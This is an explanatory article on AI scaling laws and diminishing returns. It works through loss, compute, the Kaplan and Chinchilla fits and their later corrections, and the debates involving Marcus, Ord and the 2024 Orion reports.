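# Whether scaling AI has hit diminishing returns, and whether next-token prediction can lead to general intelligence

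## How language models are trained, and what it means to scale them

A large language model is a program that takes in text and estimates which piece of text comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do agents that write software. From about 2019, AI companies improved the models mainly by scaling them, which at first meant building larger models and training them on more text with more computing power. Scaling has led to two disputes, one about whether it still improves models as much as it used to, and the other about whether a system whose training starts with predicting text can ever become generally intelligent. People arguing about one question often switch to the other without noticing.

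### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) used a list of 50,257 tokens. With that list, 16.2 billion words of web text became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains training with the sentence "I really like chocolate", treated here as four tokens. The model gets "I" and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In this example, with invented percentages, it gives "really" 5%. It then gives "like" 25% after "I really", and "chocolate" 2% after "I really like". The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 3.00, 1.39 and 3.91. Their average, 2.76, is the loss, also known as cross-entropy or log-perplexity. A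 token adds almost nothing to the loss if the model gave it a probability near 100%, and a lot if the probability was near zero.

Perplexity undoes the logarithm by raising e to the power of this quantity, which gives e^2.76, or about 16. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among 16 equally likely tokens.

Training software then adjusts the model's parameters, a very large number of values that set how strongly each part of its network acts on the next. The software works backwards from the loss to calculate which direction of change in each parameter would have lowered it, then moves each one slightly that way. If "chocolate" now gets 4%, the loss on the sentence drops to 2.53 and the perplexity to under 13. In practice, each update combines predictions from many pieces of text. Kaplan and colleagues typically pooled 512 stretches of 1,024 tokens, or about half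 a million predictions, for each update, and they made 250,000 updates. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers. Nobody programs in grammar or facts either, and the model learns them only to the extent that doing so lowers the loss.

The loss can't fall to zero, because some text is unpredictable. When a stranger names something they like, no model can know in advance whether it will be chocolate or something else. The part of the loss that comes from this unpredictability is called the irreducible loss, and its size is generally unknown. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admits that it is unknown for OpenAI's own test data, according to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*.

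In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post from November 2026, Pachocki put the loss of GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, at about 0.99 and that of its successor, GPT-4, at about 0.91, which correspond to perplexities of 2.7 and 2.5. The typical probability assigned to the correct token rose from 37% to 40%, which sounds like very little for the difference between those two models. According to Raschka, the test text is computer code, which is repetitive, and this is partly why the figures are so much lower than in the chocolate example. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, warns that different tokenizers and different data give different scores, so a loss is meaningful only when compared with another loss measured on the same text, split into tokens the same way.

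### What training costs

Compute, in this field, means the number of arithmetic operations a job takes. For training, a short formula comes close:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six comes from Kaplan and colleagues' count. To produce its probabilities, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition per token, for two operations. The backward calculation takes roughly twice as many, adding four more. The count leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the passage, which was small for the models they studied. DeepMind's Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, according to Empirical Health's *LLM-style scaling laws hold for sensor data*. Multiplying six by the parameters and the tokens gives about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. A machine doing a million billion operations every second would need nearly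 nineteen years, which is why companies use thousands of chips at once.

Doubling both the parameters and the data quadruples the computation needed for training. Developers can't easily avoid this by increasing only one of the two, because Kaplan and colleagues found that the gains then diminish.

### Three places to spend compute

Everything described so far is part of pretraining, the first and broadest phase of training. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Dwarkesh puts the amount of text used for leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may well produce four more questions, because the web contains lists of questions.

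Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. Developers first fine-tune the base model on examples of good answers. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and a scoring program or a person grades the results. Dwarkesh describes this as a way of manufacturing data. The model produces hundreds or thousands of attempts at a problem, a checker finds the ones that worked, and training makes those more probable, much as pretraining does with existing text. This description leaves out that common methods also make the failed attempts less probable. The model must already succeed some of the time, because otherwise there are no successful attempts to reinforce.

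The third place is inference, which means running the finished model. There is no backward pass, so each token takes only about two operations per parameter. For a model of Chinchilla's size, a 100-token reply takes about 1.4 × 10¹³ operations. If the same model first writes 10,000 tokens of intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought, it takes about a hundred times as many. Developers can therefore get better answers without enlarging the model by having it reason for longer, at least on problems where longer reasoning helps.

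Beren (2026) observes in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* that since GPT-3 the industry has kept using the word "scaling" while changing what it scales, from parameters to compute to data, then to data quality, and lately to reinforcement learning and reasoning. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more data and compute in initial training, while gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from compute at the time of use. So scaling may have stalled for one kind of spending but not for another. The loss reflects only spending on initial training. Pachocki concedes, in Mint's summary, that chain-of-thought reasoning drastically raises capability without changing perplexity.

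### Benchmarks, and when they stop being useful

Customers don't choose models by their loss, so developers also report scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring them. A benchmark is useful while its scores distinguish between models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score achievable in practice. If the scores cluster well below that ceiling, the paper calls this stagnation, which a new kind of model may end.

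Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 text benchmarks and found 29 saturated, the older ones more often. The trend with age is probably more reliable than the count. Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth best models with the noise expected in the scores, and the result depends heavily on how one estimates that noise. On a 400-question test where the best model scores 95% and the fifth best 93%, they use the square root of the number of questions, so the 400 count as 20, and the index is 0.93, in their "very high" band. If all 400 are counted, it is 0.24, or "low". When they recalculated the index with the full count, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, although the ranking from most to least saturated hardly changed. The index also takes the best score so far as the ceiling, so it can't by itself distinguish a solved test from one on which every model is stuck.

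When a benchmark score climbs to 97% and levels off, the plateau doesn't show whether scaling has stopped improving the models, because the test has little room left to measure improvement. Pachocki notes that the benchmarks of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 era were largely saturated by the time of GPT-4.

### Why people came to believe in scale

In 2017 most AI researchers built a separate system for each problem, such as translation or speech. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now head of its rival Anthropic, had noticed while working on speech recognition at Baidu that much of the improvement came from more data, more compute and longer training. He set out this idea in an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", part of which the journalist Kevin Roose has published in *The Essay That Started the AI Race*. Amodei wrote that intelligent behaviour comes mostly from "a large,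 minimally structured mass of computational capacity" shaped by a rich environment and a suitable training process. He compared this to making snowflakes, which form when the temperature and humidity are right and don't have to be assembled with tweezers. Roose credits the document with leading OpenAI to scale up its language models. Roose was promoting a book at the time, but several early employees told him the document had changed their minds.

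Amodei's formulation was not specific to text or prediction, but language models became the test case. According to Pachocki, GPT-2, in 2019, was arguably the first model to write coherent paragraphs consistently. GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. GPT-3.5 could hold a conversation, and GPT-4, in 2023, could use a chain of thought productively. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which loss.

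Kaplan and colleagues trained models from 768 parameters up to 1.5 billion and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve, called a scaling law, as parameters, data and compute grew. They saw no sign of the curve flattening at the top of their range, but said that it must flatten eventually. Companies could now estimate a larger model's loss before paying to train it. Wolfe points out in *Scaling Laws for LLMs* that this gave developers the confidence to keep investing.

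Some people go well beyond the scaling laws and hold the scaling hypothesis, the view that existing methods, given enough data and compute, will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system at or above human level across most intellectual tasks. Scaling laws predict only a model's loss, so the hypothesis also relies on the belief that a low enough loss would bring AGI.

### Marcus's objection

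In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an essay in the magazine Nautilus, the psychologist and entrepreneur Gary Marcus disputed the idea that scaling would lead to true AI. He argued that scaling had improved the prediction of words in a sentence, which is not the deep comprehension that true AI would need. He also wrote that the scaling laws were observations and might stop holding, as Moore's law for computer chips arguably had. He suspected that this had already begun, because research at DeepMind and elsewhere on models larger than GPT-3 had found scaling faltering on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He proposed combining neural networks with the older symbolic AI, which works by explicit rules. As support, he cited a 2021 contest in the dungeon game NetHack, where a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by about three to one.

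One of his examples was a prompt about a thirsty person who pours a spoonful of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued it with "drink it. You are now dead." A single bad continuation is weak evidence about a method, because it can't show whether a larger model would repeat the mistake. The DeepMind results were better evidence because they compared models of different sizes, but they also predate GPT-4. The first complaint is different because it would stand even if the loss kept falling as predicted for decades.

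Silicon Valley was scornful of Marcus's 2022 essay. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, collects the replies, including Sam Altman's wish for "the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic" and Yann LeCun's remark that cars with AI driving assistance weren't hitting walls either. In a later interview with Communications of the ACM, Marcus said the essay was about why scaling would not get to AGI. That fairly describes his first complaint, but the passage on diminishing returns makes a separate claim, which measurement could refute without refuting the first.

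### Two questions

The first question is how much another unit of scale improves a system now compared with before. Measurements can answer this, but they have to be made separately for pretraining, post-training and inference. The second question is whether systems built on next-token prediction can become generally intelligent. Today's systems are first trained to predict the next token and still write one token at a time, but reinforcement learning then adjusts them to get results, so an argument against pure text prediction may not apply to them.

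Scaling could slow even if next-token prediction can lead to general intelligence. Fresh text might run out, or the next useful drop in loss might cost more than any company can raise. General intelligence could then still be reachable by the same method, once chips are cheaper or algorithms learn more from each token. Something a little like this may already have happened at OpenAI. Zvi reads the company's published losses as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, followed by a large improvement from GPT-5.3 on. On that reading, pretraining had not reached its limit during the flat years. Post-training continued to improve capabilities in the meantime.

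The loss could also fall to its floor, as predicted, and still leave the model short of general intelligence. A model at the floor would predict human text as well as anything can, but some people who accept the scaling results doubt that it could learn a new job from a few weeks' experience. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, but reports that several leading researchers have left AI companies to build something else. They now include LeCun, who said before leaving Meta in 2025 that scaling language models alone would not reach human-level AI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, once promised that with a big enough network and dataset "success is guaranteed", but now says the field is back in an age of research. How far short a model at the floor would fall also depends on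 the definition of AGI, and definitions differ enough to change whether the same model qualifies.

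## Four meanings of diminishing returns

How much another unit of scale buys depends on what one counts as a return. Someone who says that AI has reached diminishing returns may be making any of four claims:

- Returns in loss shrink: each doubling of compute lowers the loss by less than the doubling before it. The evidence is the curve that researchers fit to the losses of many training runs.
- Results fall below the scaling law: a new model's loss comes out higher than the law predicted from smaller models. To show this, one needs the prediction, the model's size and data, and its loss on the same test text.
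- Returns in capability shrink: the same increase in scale adds fewer solved tasks than it used to. The evidence has to come from tests that still have room at the top, taken by models of known training compute.
- Returns in money shrink: the next dollar of training brings in less revenue, or replaces less paid work, than the last one. This takes financial figures, and test scores can't stand in for them.

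Nobody disputes that each further doubling in scale lowers the loss by less. Kaplan and colleagues stated this in 2020. The curve they found is a power law, so multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by a fixed factor. In their fit, doubling a model's parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95, so each doubling took 5% off a smaller number than the last. None of the other three claims follows from this.

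### The formula for the loss

In 2022 a team at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the final losses to this formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and E is the irreducible loss. A/N^a is the loss added by the model's finite size, since a small network can't represent every pattern in text however long it trains. B/D^b is the loss added by finite training, since the model has seen only a sample of text and made a limited number of updates. These two terms make up the reducible loss, and they shrink towards zero as N and D grow.

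The other five letters are constants, which fitting software finds by searching for the values that bring the formula closest to the measured losses. A search from one starting guess can get stuck, so the software tries 4,500 of them and keeps the best result. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes this approach as still widely used. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. Putting in the size and data of DeepMind's own model Chinchilla, and then multiplying both by ten twice over, gives:

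| Parameters | Tokens | Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |

The first hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.12 and the second by only 0.06. Perplexity falls from 6.9 to 6.1 to 5.8, with a floor at 5.4. But each increase halves the reducible part of the loss, from 0.25 to 0.12 to 0.06. Someone could accurately describe these results as either steady progress or a method nearing its limit.

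### Why two teams found different laws

Kaplan and colleagues advised that, with ten times the compute, the model should be 5.5 times larger and the training data 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.73 in the first study and about 0.50 in the second.

The difference mattered because developers had been following the earlier advice. Most large models of the time trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters, so it trained on about one token per parameter, while the new law recommended about twenty. By the published formula, Gopher's size penalty was only 0.05 but its data penalty was 0.25, for a loss of 1.99. Chinchilla used roughly the same compute but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the training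 text, for a loss of 1.94 by the same formula. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. Anyone who measured the returns to scale from the models of 2020 and 2021 would have underestimated them, because much of the compute went into models that were too large for the amount of text they were trained on.

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that Kaplan's team had made a mistake with the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training. Kaplan's team had used the same long schedule for every run, so when they measured the loss partway through, the learning rate was still high. That made the loss higher than it would have been at the end of a short run with its own schedule.

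*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) tested this explanation by rebuilding the 2020 set-up and correcting it step by step, over more than 900 training runs. On the main dataset, the rebuilt version gave an exponent of 0.84. (Kaplan's team had measured 0.88, then got 0.73 after adjusting for batch size, the amount of text per update.) The 2020 study had left out the computation in the network's last layer, which was about 10% of the total in the larger models and about 90% in the smallest. Including it lowered the exponent to 0.71. Shortening the warm-up, an opening phase in which the learning rate rises, lowered it to 0.60. Matching the later decay of the learning rate to each run's length, which Hoffmann had suspected was the cause, lowered it only to 0.57. When Porian and colleagues instead used no decay and tuned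 the batch size and two other training settings for each model size, they got 0.50.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) used the DeepMind formula to simulate training at the small model sizes in Kaplan's study. They counted parameters as Kaplan's team had, leaving out the embeddings (the tables that turn tokens into numbers), which are a negligible share of a large model but about half of one with 20 million parameters. The simulation gave exponents of 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. The two 2024 papers explain the disagreement slightly differently, but both rule out the learning-rate decay as the cause and attribute much of the disagreement to what the 2020 study counted. The old law described small models reasonably well but failed when people extended it to large ones, which is a good reason to be cautious about extending its successor.

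### Correcting the constants

The 2022 formula also had a fault. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best allocation in three ways. The constants above came from the third and implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other two methods gave the 20 that the team used for Chinchilla.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed DeepMind's data from a published chart, reading the losses from the colours of 245 dots and leaving out five outliers. DeepMind's published constants fitted these points badly. Its stated confidence intervals were also implausibly narrow. Intervals that narrow would have needed about 600,000 training runs, and the team had probably made fewer than 500. One cause was rounding. DeepMind's paper printed b as 0.28 when the fitted value was 0.2849, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The other cause,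 which DeepMind's team confirmed, was a mistake in the fitting software, which averaged the errors instead of summing them and stopped searching too early.

The corrected constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, a = 0.348, B = 2,085 and b = 0.366. They imply about 20 tokens per parameter, so correcting the mistake did not change the advice to grow models and data together. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that later work has found this advice robust to sizable perturbations.

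With the new constants, Chinchilla's loss comes out at 1.97, and ten times the parameters and data bring it to 1.89. That removes 56% of the reducible part, compared with 50% under the published constants. But the reducible part is smaller, 0.16 instead of 0.25, because the estimated floor is higher. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) refits 217 of the smaller DeepMind runs and puts the floor higher still, at about 1.9. The fits give similar losses for models of the sizes that DeepMind trained, but they give different estimates of how much loss is left to remove, which is the most useful number for judging whether pretraining is nearly exhausted.

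### What would count as a break in the law

Kaplan and colleagues predicted that their scaling law would fail at large scale, because their formulas for compute and data contradicted each other there. Given how slowly they expected the training text to grow, the compute formula predicted a lower loss than the data formula allowed. They estimated that the two curves crossed at about 8.6 × 10²³ operations and a trillion parameters, but warned that this could be off by a factor of ten either way. They conjectured that language models might reach their best possible performance around that point.

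Chinchilla, at 5.9 × 10²³ operations, came close to that point. GPT-4 was plainly better than its predecessors, and it passed that point by a factor of more than twenty if the common estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ operations is right. The contradiction depended on data growing slowly, and by then the DeepMind result had given developers a reason to use more data. So scaling can keep working even when a particular formula fails, because developers change how they train their models.

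A disappointing new model therefore doesn't by itself show a break. The company might have used too little data for the model's size, tuned the training badly, or got exactly the small improvement in loss that the law predicted. A published loss, such as those from OpenAI examined in a later section, can reveal a break only when compared with the loss the law predicted. Hoffmann and colleagues did report a mild bend in their own data, with the best model size growing a little more slowly at large compute budgets than a straight power law predicts. They took this to mean that they might still be overestimating how large models should be.

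### From loss to capability

The formula predicts a gap of about 0.06 between Gopher and Chinchilla, or 0.03 with the corrected constants. Although this gap is small, Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher than Gopher on MMLU and 10.7 points higher on BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks. But it did worse than Gopher on four of the 57 MMLU subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics, and no better on two others.

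Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with any given skill. Suppose a skill matters for one token in a thousand, and a larger model raises the probability it gives the right token in those places from 1% to 90%. The average loss falls by 0.0045, which is under 4% of the drop between the first two rows of the table. A very slight improvement in predicting common tokens, such as commas, could reduce the loss by the same amount.

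Kaplan and colleagues had foreseen something like this. They compared the loss to the size of an economy, which can grow smoothly without showing which inventions are behind the growth. In 2022 *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Jason Wei and colleagues, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. On some tasks, such as arithmetic with several digits, accuracy stayed near zero over a wide range of sizes and then rose steeply.

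Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, which argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. If a ten-token answer counts as correct only when every token is right, a model that gets each token right half the time gets 0.1% of answers right. At 80% per token it gets 11%, at 90% it gets 35%, and at 95% it gets 60%. So even if accuracy per token improves gradually, a chart of correct answers looks flat at first. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit on arithmetic problems by counting wrong tokens, the sudden jumps became smooth slopes.

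This is good evidence that a finer score can reveal progress that a strict score misses. It's weaker evidence that the jumps aren't real, because for many purposes the strict score is the right one. A bank transfer with one wrong digit, for example, is useless. The re-scoring also can't show that every reported jump has the same cause. For the dispute about returns, a flat score near the bottom of a scale is as uninformative as one near the top, because the model may be improving in both cases.

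### Small error rates and long tasks

The arithmetic that makes a ten-token answer hard to get right applies to any job with many steps, and Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use it to argue that short tests understate progress. Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and that one mistake ruins the job. It then finishes t steps with probability p^t. The longest job that it finishes with probability s is

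H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For an even chance of success, s is 0.5. At 99% accuracy per step, H is 0.693/0.01005, or about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it is about 693. The model could then do jobs ten times as long, though a benchmark of single steps would show an improvement of only 0.9 percentage points. Yann LeCun had used the same compounding to argue that long outputs are bound to go wrong, an argument discussed later.

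To double the length of job it can complete, a model has to halve its error rate per step. Raising its accuracy from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length, and so does each further rise, to 99.75% and then to about 99.88%. On a benchmark, these gains look like a curve levelling off. The length also depends heavily on the chance of success the user wants. A user who wants a job to succeed nine times in ten can trust the 99% model with only about 10 steps, and a 99.9% model with about 105.

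Real models might not behave this way, so Sinha and colleagues built a test that required neither knowledge nor planning. They gave each model a dictionary in which common five-letter words stood for whole numbers between -99 and 99. In each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They tested models with 4 to 32 billion parameters from two open families, Qwen3 and Gemma3, and had them answer without writing out any reasoning.

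All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best of them, with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of getting through fifteen turns without a mistake. Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones, and the benefit of size didn't appear to shrink. Sinha and colleagues declined to call this a scaling law because they tested at most four sizes from any one model family.

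The experiment also undermined the formula's assumption of a constant error rate. The more wrong totals the researchers planted in the record of earlier turns, the lower the model's accuracy at turn 100. They suggest that a model trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text will continue a transcript full of mistakes with more mistakes. Accuracy also fell for models with more than 200 billion parameters. It did not fall for versions of Qwen3 trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering, even when every earlier total was wrong.

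Another test measured the longest list of numbers that each model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even very large models failed beyond about six numbers. Among the leading models of 2025, which did reason first, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If errors were independent, Gemini's accuracy per step would be about 99.81% and GPT-5's about 99.99%, a difference too small to notice on an ordinary benchmark.

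Adding up numbers is very different from most paid work. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that doing better on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world jobs. Such jobs offer many possible actions at each step and more than one good plan. Workers can often spot and undo mistakes, but the paper's scoring doesn't allow for this. A computer can also add a list of numbers in parallel, so the single-turn test isn't a strict measure of how many consecutive steps a model can carry out.

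More realistic tasks provide some support. The philosopher Toby Ord writes that, in his analysis of AI agents, their lower success on longer tasks fits a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. This is the same mathematics with minutes in place of steps. His finding is notable because he has also made one of the best-known cases that the returns to scaling are poor.

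### How steep the cost is

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Ord points out that scaling laws appear as straight lines on charts because each step along the horizontal axis multiplies the compute. In Kaplan's chart, halving the loss from 6 to 3 takes a million times as much compute. The exponent for compute is 0.05, so the compute needed grows as the twentieth power of the improvement, and 2²⁰ is about a million. He finds a similar pattern in the GPT models, where each step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to GPT-4 took about 70 times more compute, and in OpenAI's reasoning model o1, whose accuracy on a mathematics test rose in equal steps as its compute grew by equal multiples. He cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of about three each year, but he thinks they don't change the shape of the curve. He concludes that the laws are evidence of "poor but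 predictable scaling".

But the figure of a million depends on Kaplan's formula, which has no irreducible term and so treats the whole loss as something compute could remove. Chinchilla's loss was 1.97 and the floor is near 1.8, so no amount of compute could halve that loss. Compute can halve the reducible part, which takes about 90 times as much compute by the original DeepMind fit and about 50 times by the corrected one. Ord told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that halving the remaining error takes a million times the compute. That is true of the total loss in Kaplan's formula, but if "remaining error" means the part a model could still remove, the figure is more than ten thousand times too high.

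The floor can also explain why the loss in the DeepMind chart bends away from a straight line. Ord reads the bend as returns even worse than a power law, but a curve approaching a floor bends on such a chart even when its distance from the floor shrinks as a perfect power law. Porian and colleagues found that their best losses fitted a curve of this kind fairly well.

Halving the loss is an odd unit of progress, because few people would describe the result as a model that is twice as good. Reducing the loss from 6 to 3, for example, reduces perplexity from about 400 to about 20.

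Much of the argument still holds after these corrections. Halving the reducible loss still takes fifty times the compute, and halving it again takes another fifty-fold increase. The formula from Sinha and colleagues doesn't change this, because it relates accuracy per step to the length of a job and leaves out how much compute that accuracy requires. Suppose that the error rate per step fell only as fast as the reducible loss, halving with every fifty-fold increase in compute. The length of job a model could complete would then double with each increase. Progress would look much faster on a chart of job lengths than on a chart of benchmark scores, but the compute required would be the same.

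In practice, job lengths have grown faster than that. Sinha and colleagues cite early-2025 measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, which showed that the length of software task leading models could complete half the time was doubling every seven months. The Forethought essay estimates that compute grew about fourfold a year and algorithms became three times as efficient, so effective compute grew about twelvefold a year, or about fourfold every seven months. Task length therefore doubled with each fourfold increase in effective compute, far less than a fiftyfold increase. This is a rough comparison between two trends over time, and it can't separate the effect of pretraining from the effects of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which were also improving. But it suggests that the compute needed to reduce loss is a bad guide to the compute needed to improve capability.

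### What a gain is worth

Ord accepts that revenue might rise much faster than technical quality, perhaps fast enough for each extra dollar invested to earn more than the one before, so he doesn't conclude that companies are wasting their money. He thinks this could explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can. If profits from one generation of models pay for the next, companies can keep scaling until power, chips or training text run short. A later section covers what they actually spend and earn.

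Sinha and colleagues have a more specific reason to expect good financial returns, which is that employers pay people for their time. If a model's value rises with the length of the jobs it can finish, steady gains in length can be worth paying for even when scores on short tests barely improve. Whether they are also depends on how much compute those gains take. If doubling the length took fifty times the compute, costs would grow faster than value unless a job twice as long were worth far more than twice as much. If it took four times the compute, value could keep up with costs much more easily.

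Value might also rise in jumps as spending increases. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a post on the forum LessWrong, agrees that poor returns probably matter for everyday use, but says a single $100,000 query might solve an open research problem that a $100 query couldn't. The post's author doesn't know whether such thresholds exist. If they do, the average return per dollar would be a poor guide to whether the next increase in spending is worthwhile.

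Scaling laws also don't measure what a company pays for compute. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* (Lu, 2026) interprets the compute in the law as an abstract quantity of work that leaves out how machines carry it out, so the practical burden depends on other things too. For example, if chips have become cheaper by then, a hundred times as many operations will cost less than a hundred times as much.

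Companies already accept a higher loss to save money on running their models. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-3 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,875 per parameter, while the optimal number under the DeepMind law is 20. Training it took slightly more compute than training Chinchilla, and the corrected formula gives it a higher loss, 2.02 against 1.97. The loss comparison is only approximate because the two models were trained on different text. But LLaMA-3 8B needs only about a ninth as much computation as Chinchilla for each token it reads or writes.

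## Did rival companies reach the same ceiling?

Developers of leading models rarely publish their size, training data or loss, so outsiders usually can't check a new model against a scaling law. Critics of scaling have compared the finished products instead. Marcus in particular argues from a coincidence: companies that compete fiercely and spend separately keep ending up with models of about the same quality. Pieced together from his essays of 2024 and 2025, the argument has four steps:

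1. Several companies trained models on a much larger scale than GPT-4.
2. Those models all came out at about the same level.
3. The best explanation is a limit in the method they share.
4. More scale will therefore not help much.

The argument doesn't rely on inside information. Bad luck or bad engineering could explain one disappointing model, but they are unlikely to be the explanation if five companies get the same result.

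### What Marcus saw in April 2024

The business professor Ethan Mollick had claimed that the capabilities of language models were doubling every 5 to 14 months. In April 2024, Marcus pointed out in *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns* that the study behind this figure had instead measured the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, and found that this compute halved about every eight months. He then looked for evidence on capability itself.

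On MMLU, the exam-like test on which Chinchilla beat Gopher, he found a huge improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3, another from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and very little from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo, thirteen months later. He acknowledged that a model already at 85% can't gain another 30 points, and he thought the practical ceiling might be about 95%. His gut sense was that the models hadn't reached it yet.

Marcus also looked at a test on which models still had much room to improve. In Connections, a daily New York Times puzzle, the player sorts 16 words into four groups of four, each with a hidden link. Marcus guessed that bright people score 90% or more. The entrepreneur Lech Mazur had tried 267 of the puzzles on a range of models and reported scores of 4.2 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 27.3 for Claude 3 Opus and 31.0 for GPT-4 Turbo. Marcus saw a big leap from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in these data, then only a modest one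 to GPT-4 Turbo. He also noted that five to seven recent models were level with GPT-4 and that none was decisively ahead.

He was right about those thirteen months. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scores 126.2 and the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo scores 127.6, a difference well within the margin of error.

But Marcus didn't estimate how much compute the rival companies had used. If the scaling laws hold, a company that uses about as much compute as OpenAI used for GPT-4 should get a model of about the same quality. Both sides would therefore expect five companies to catch up with the leader. Evidence of a ceiling would have to come from models that were trained with much more compute than GPT-4 and still did no better.

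### The reports of November 2024

The first signs of such a model came from inside OpenAI. In November 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported on the company's next large model, code-named Orion. In May, Altman had told staff he expected it to be significantly better than the previous flagship. Employees who had used or tested Orion said it beat earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3. It was better at language tasks but possibly no better at coding, and it might cost more to run. Employees and outside researchers blamed a shortage of good training text. OpenAI had added text written by earlier models, which made Orion resemble them.

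Similar reports about other companies followed within days. Tech Brew's *Top AI models may have hit a wall* cited The Information, Bloomberg and Reuters in reporting that at least three companies, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, might be getting diminishing returns. Reuters's *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024) cited three people who knew of delays and disappointing results at major AI labs trying to outperform GPT-4. Sutskever told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. "The 2010s were the age of scaling," he said, and now everyone was looking for the next thing.

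This carried weight because few people had done more than Sutskever to promote scaling. But he had left OpenAI earlier that year, and his new company, Safe Superintelligence, was working on an alternative to scaling pretraining, so he had an interest in saying that the old approach was finished. He also gave no figures, so the plateau could have been in loss, capability or financial return. Hu and Tong also list practical obstacles: long training runs could break down when hardware failed, power was short, and the companies had used up the easily accessible text.

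In a comment on Econlib (2024), the writer Gwern, known for his essays on scaling, pointed out that the scaling laws had predicted diminishing returns all along. The rumours mattered because they seemed to describe something worse. But as he said on Econlib, they were too vague to show what had gone wrong. Nobody outside OpenAI had both the loss that the company predicted for Orion and the loss that it got. (OpenAI published some loss figures two years later, and a later section examines them.)

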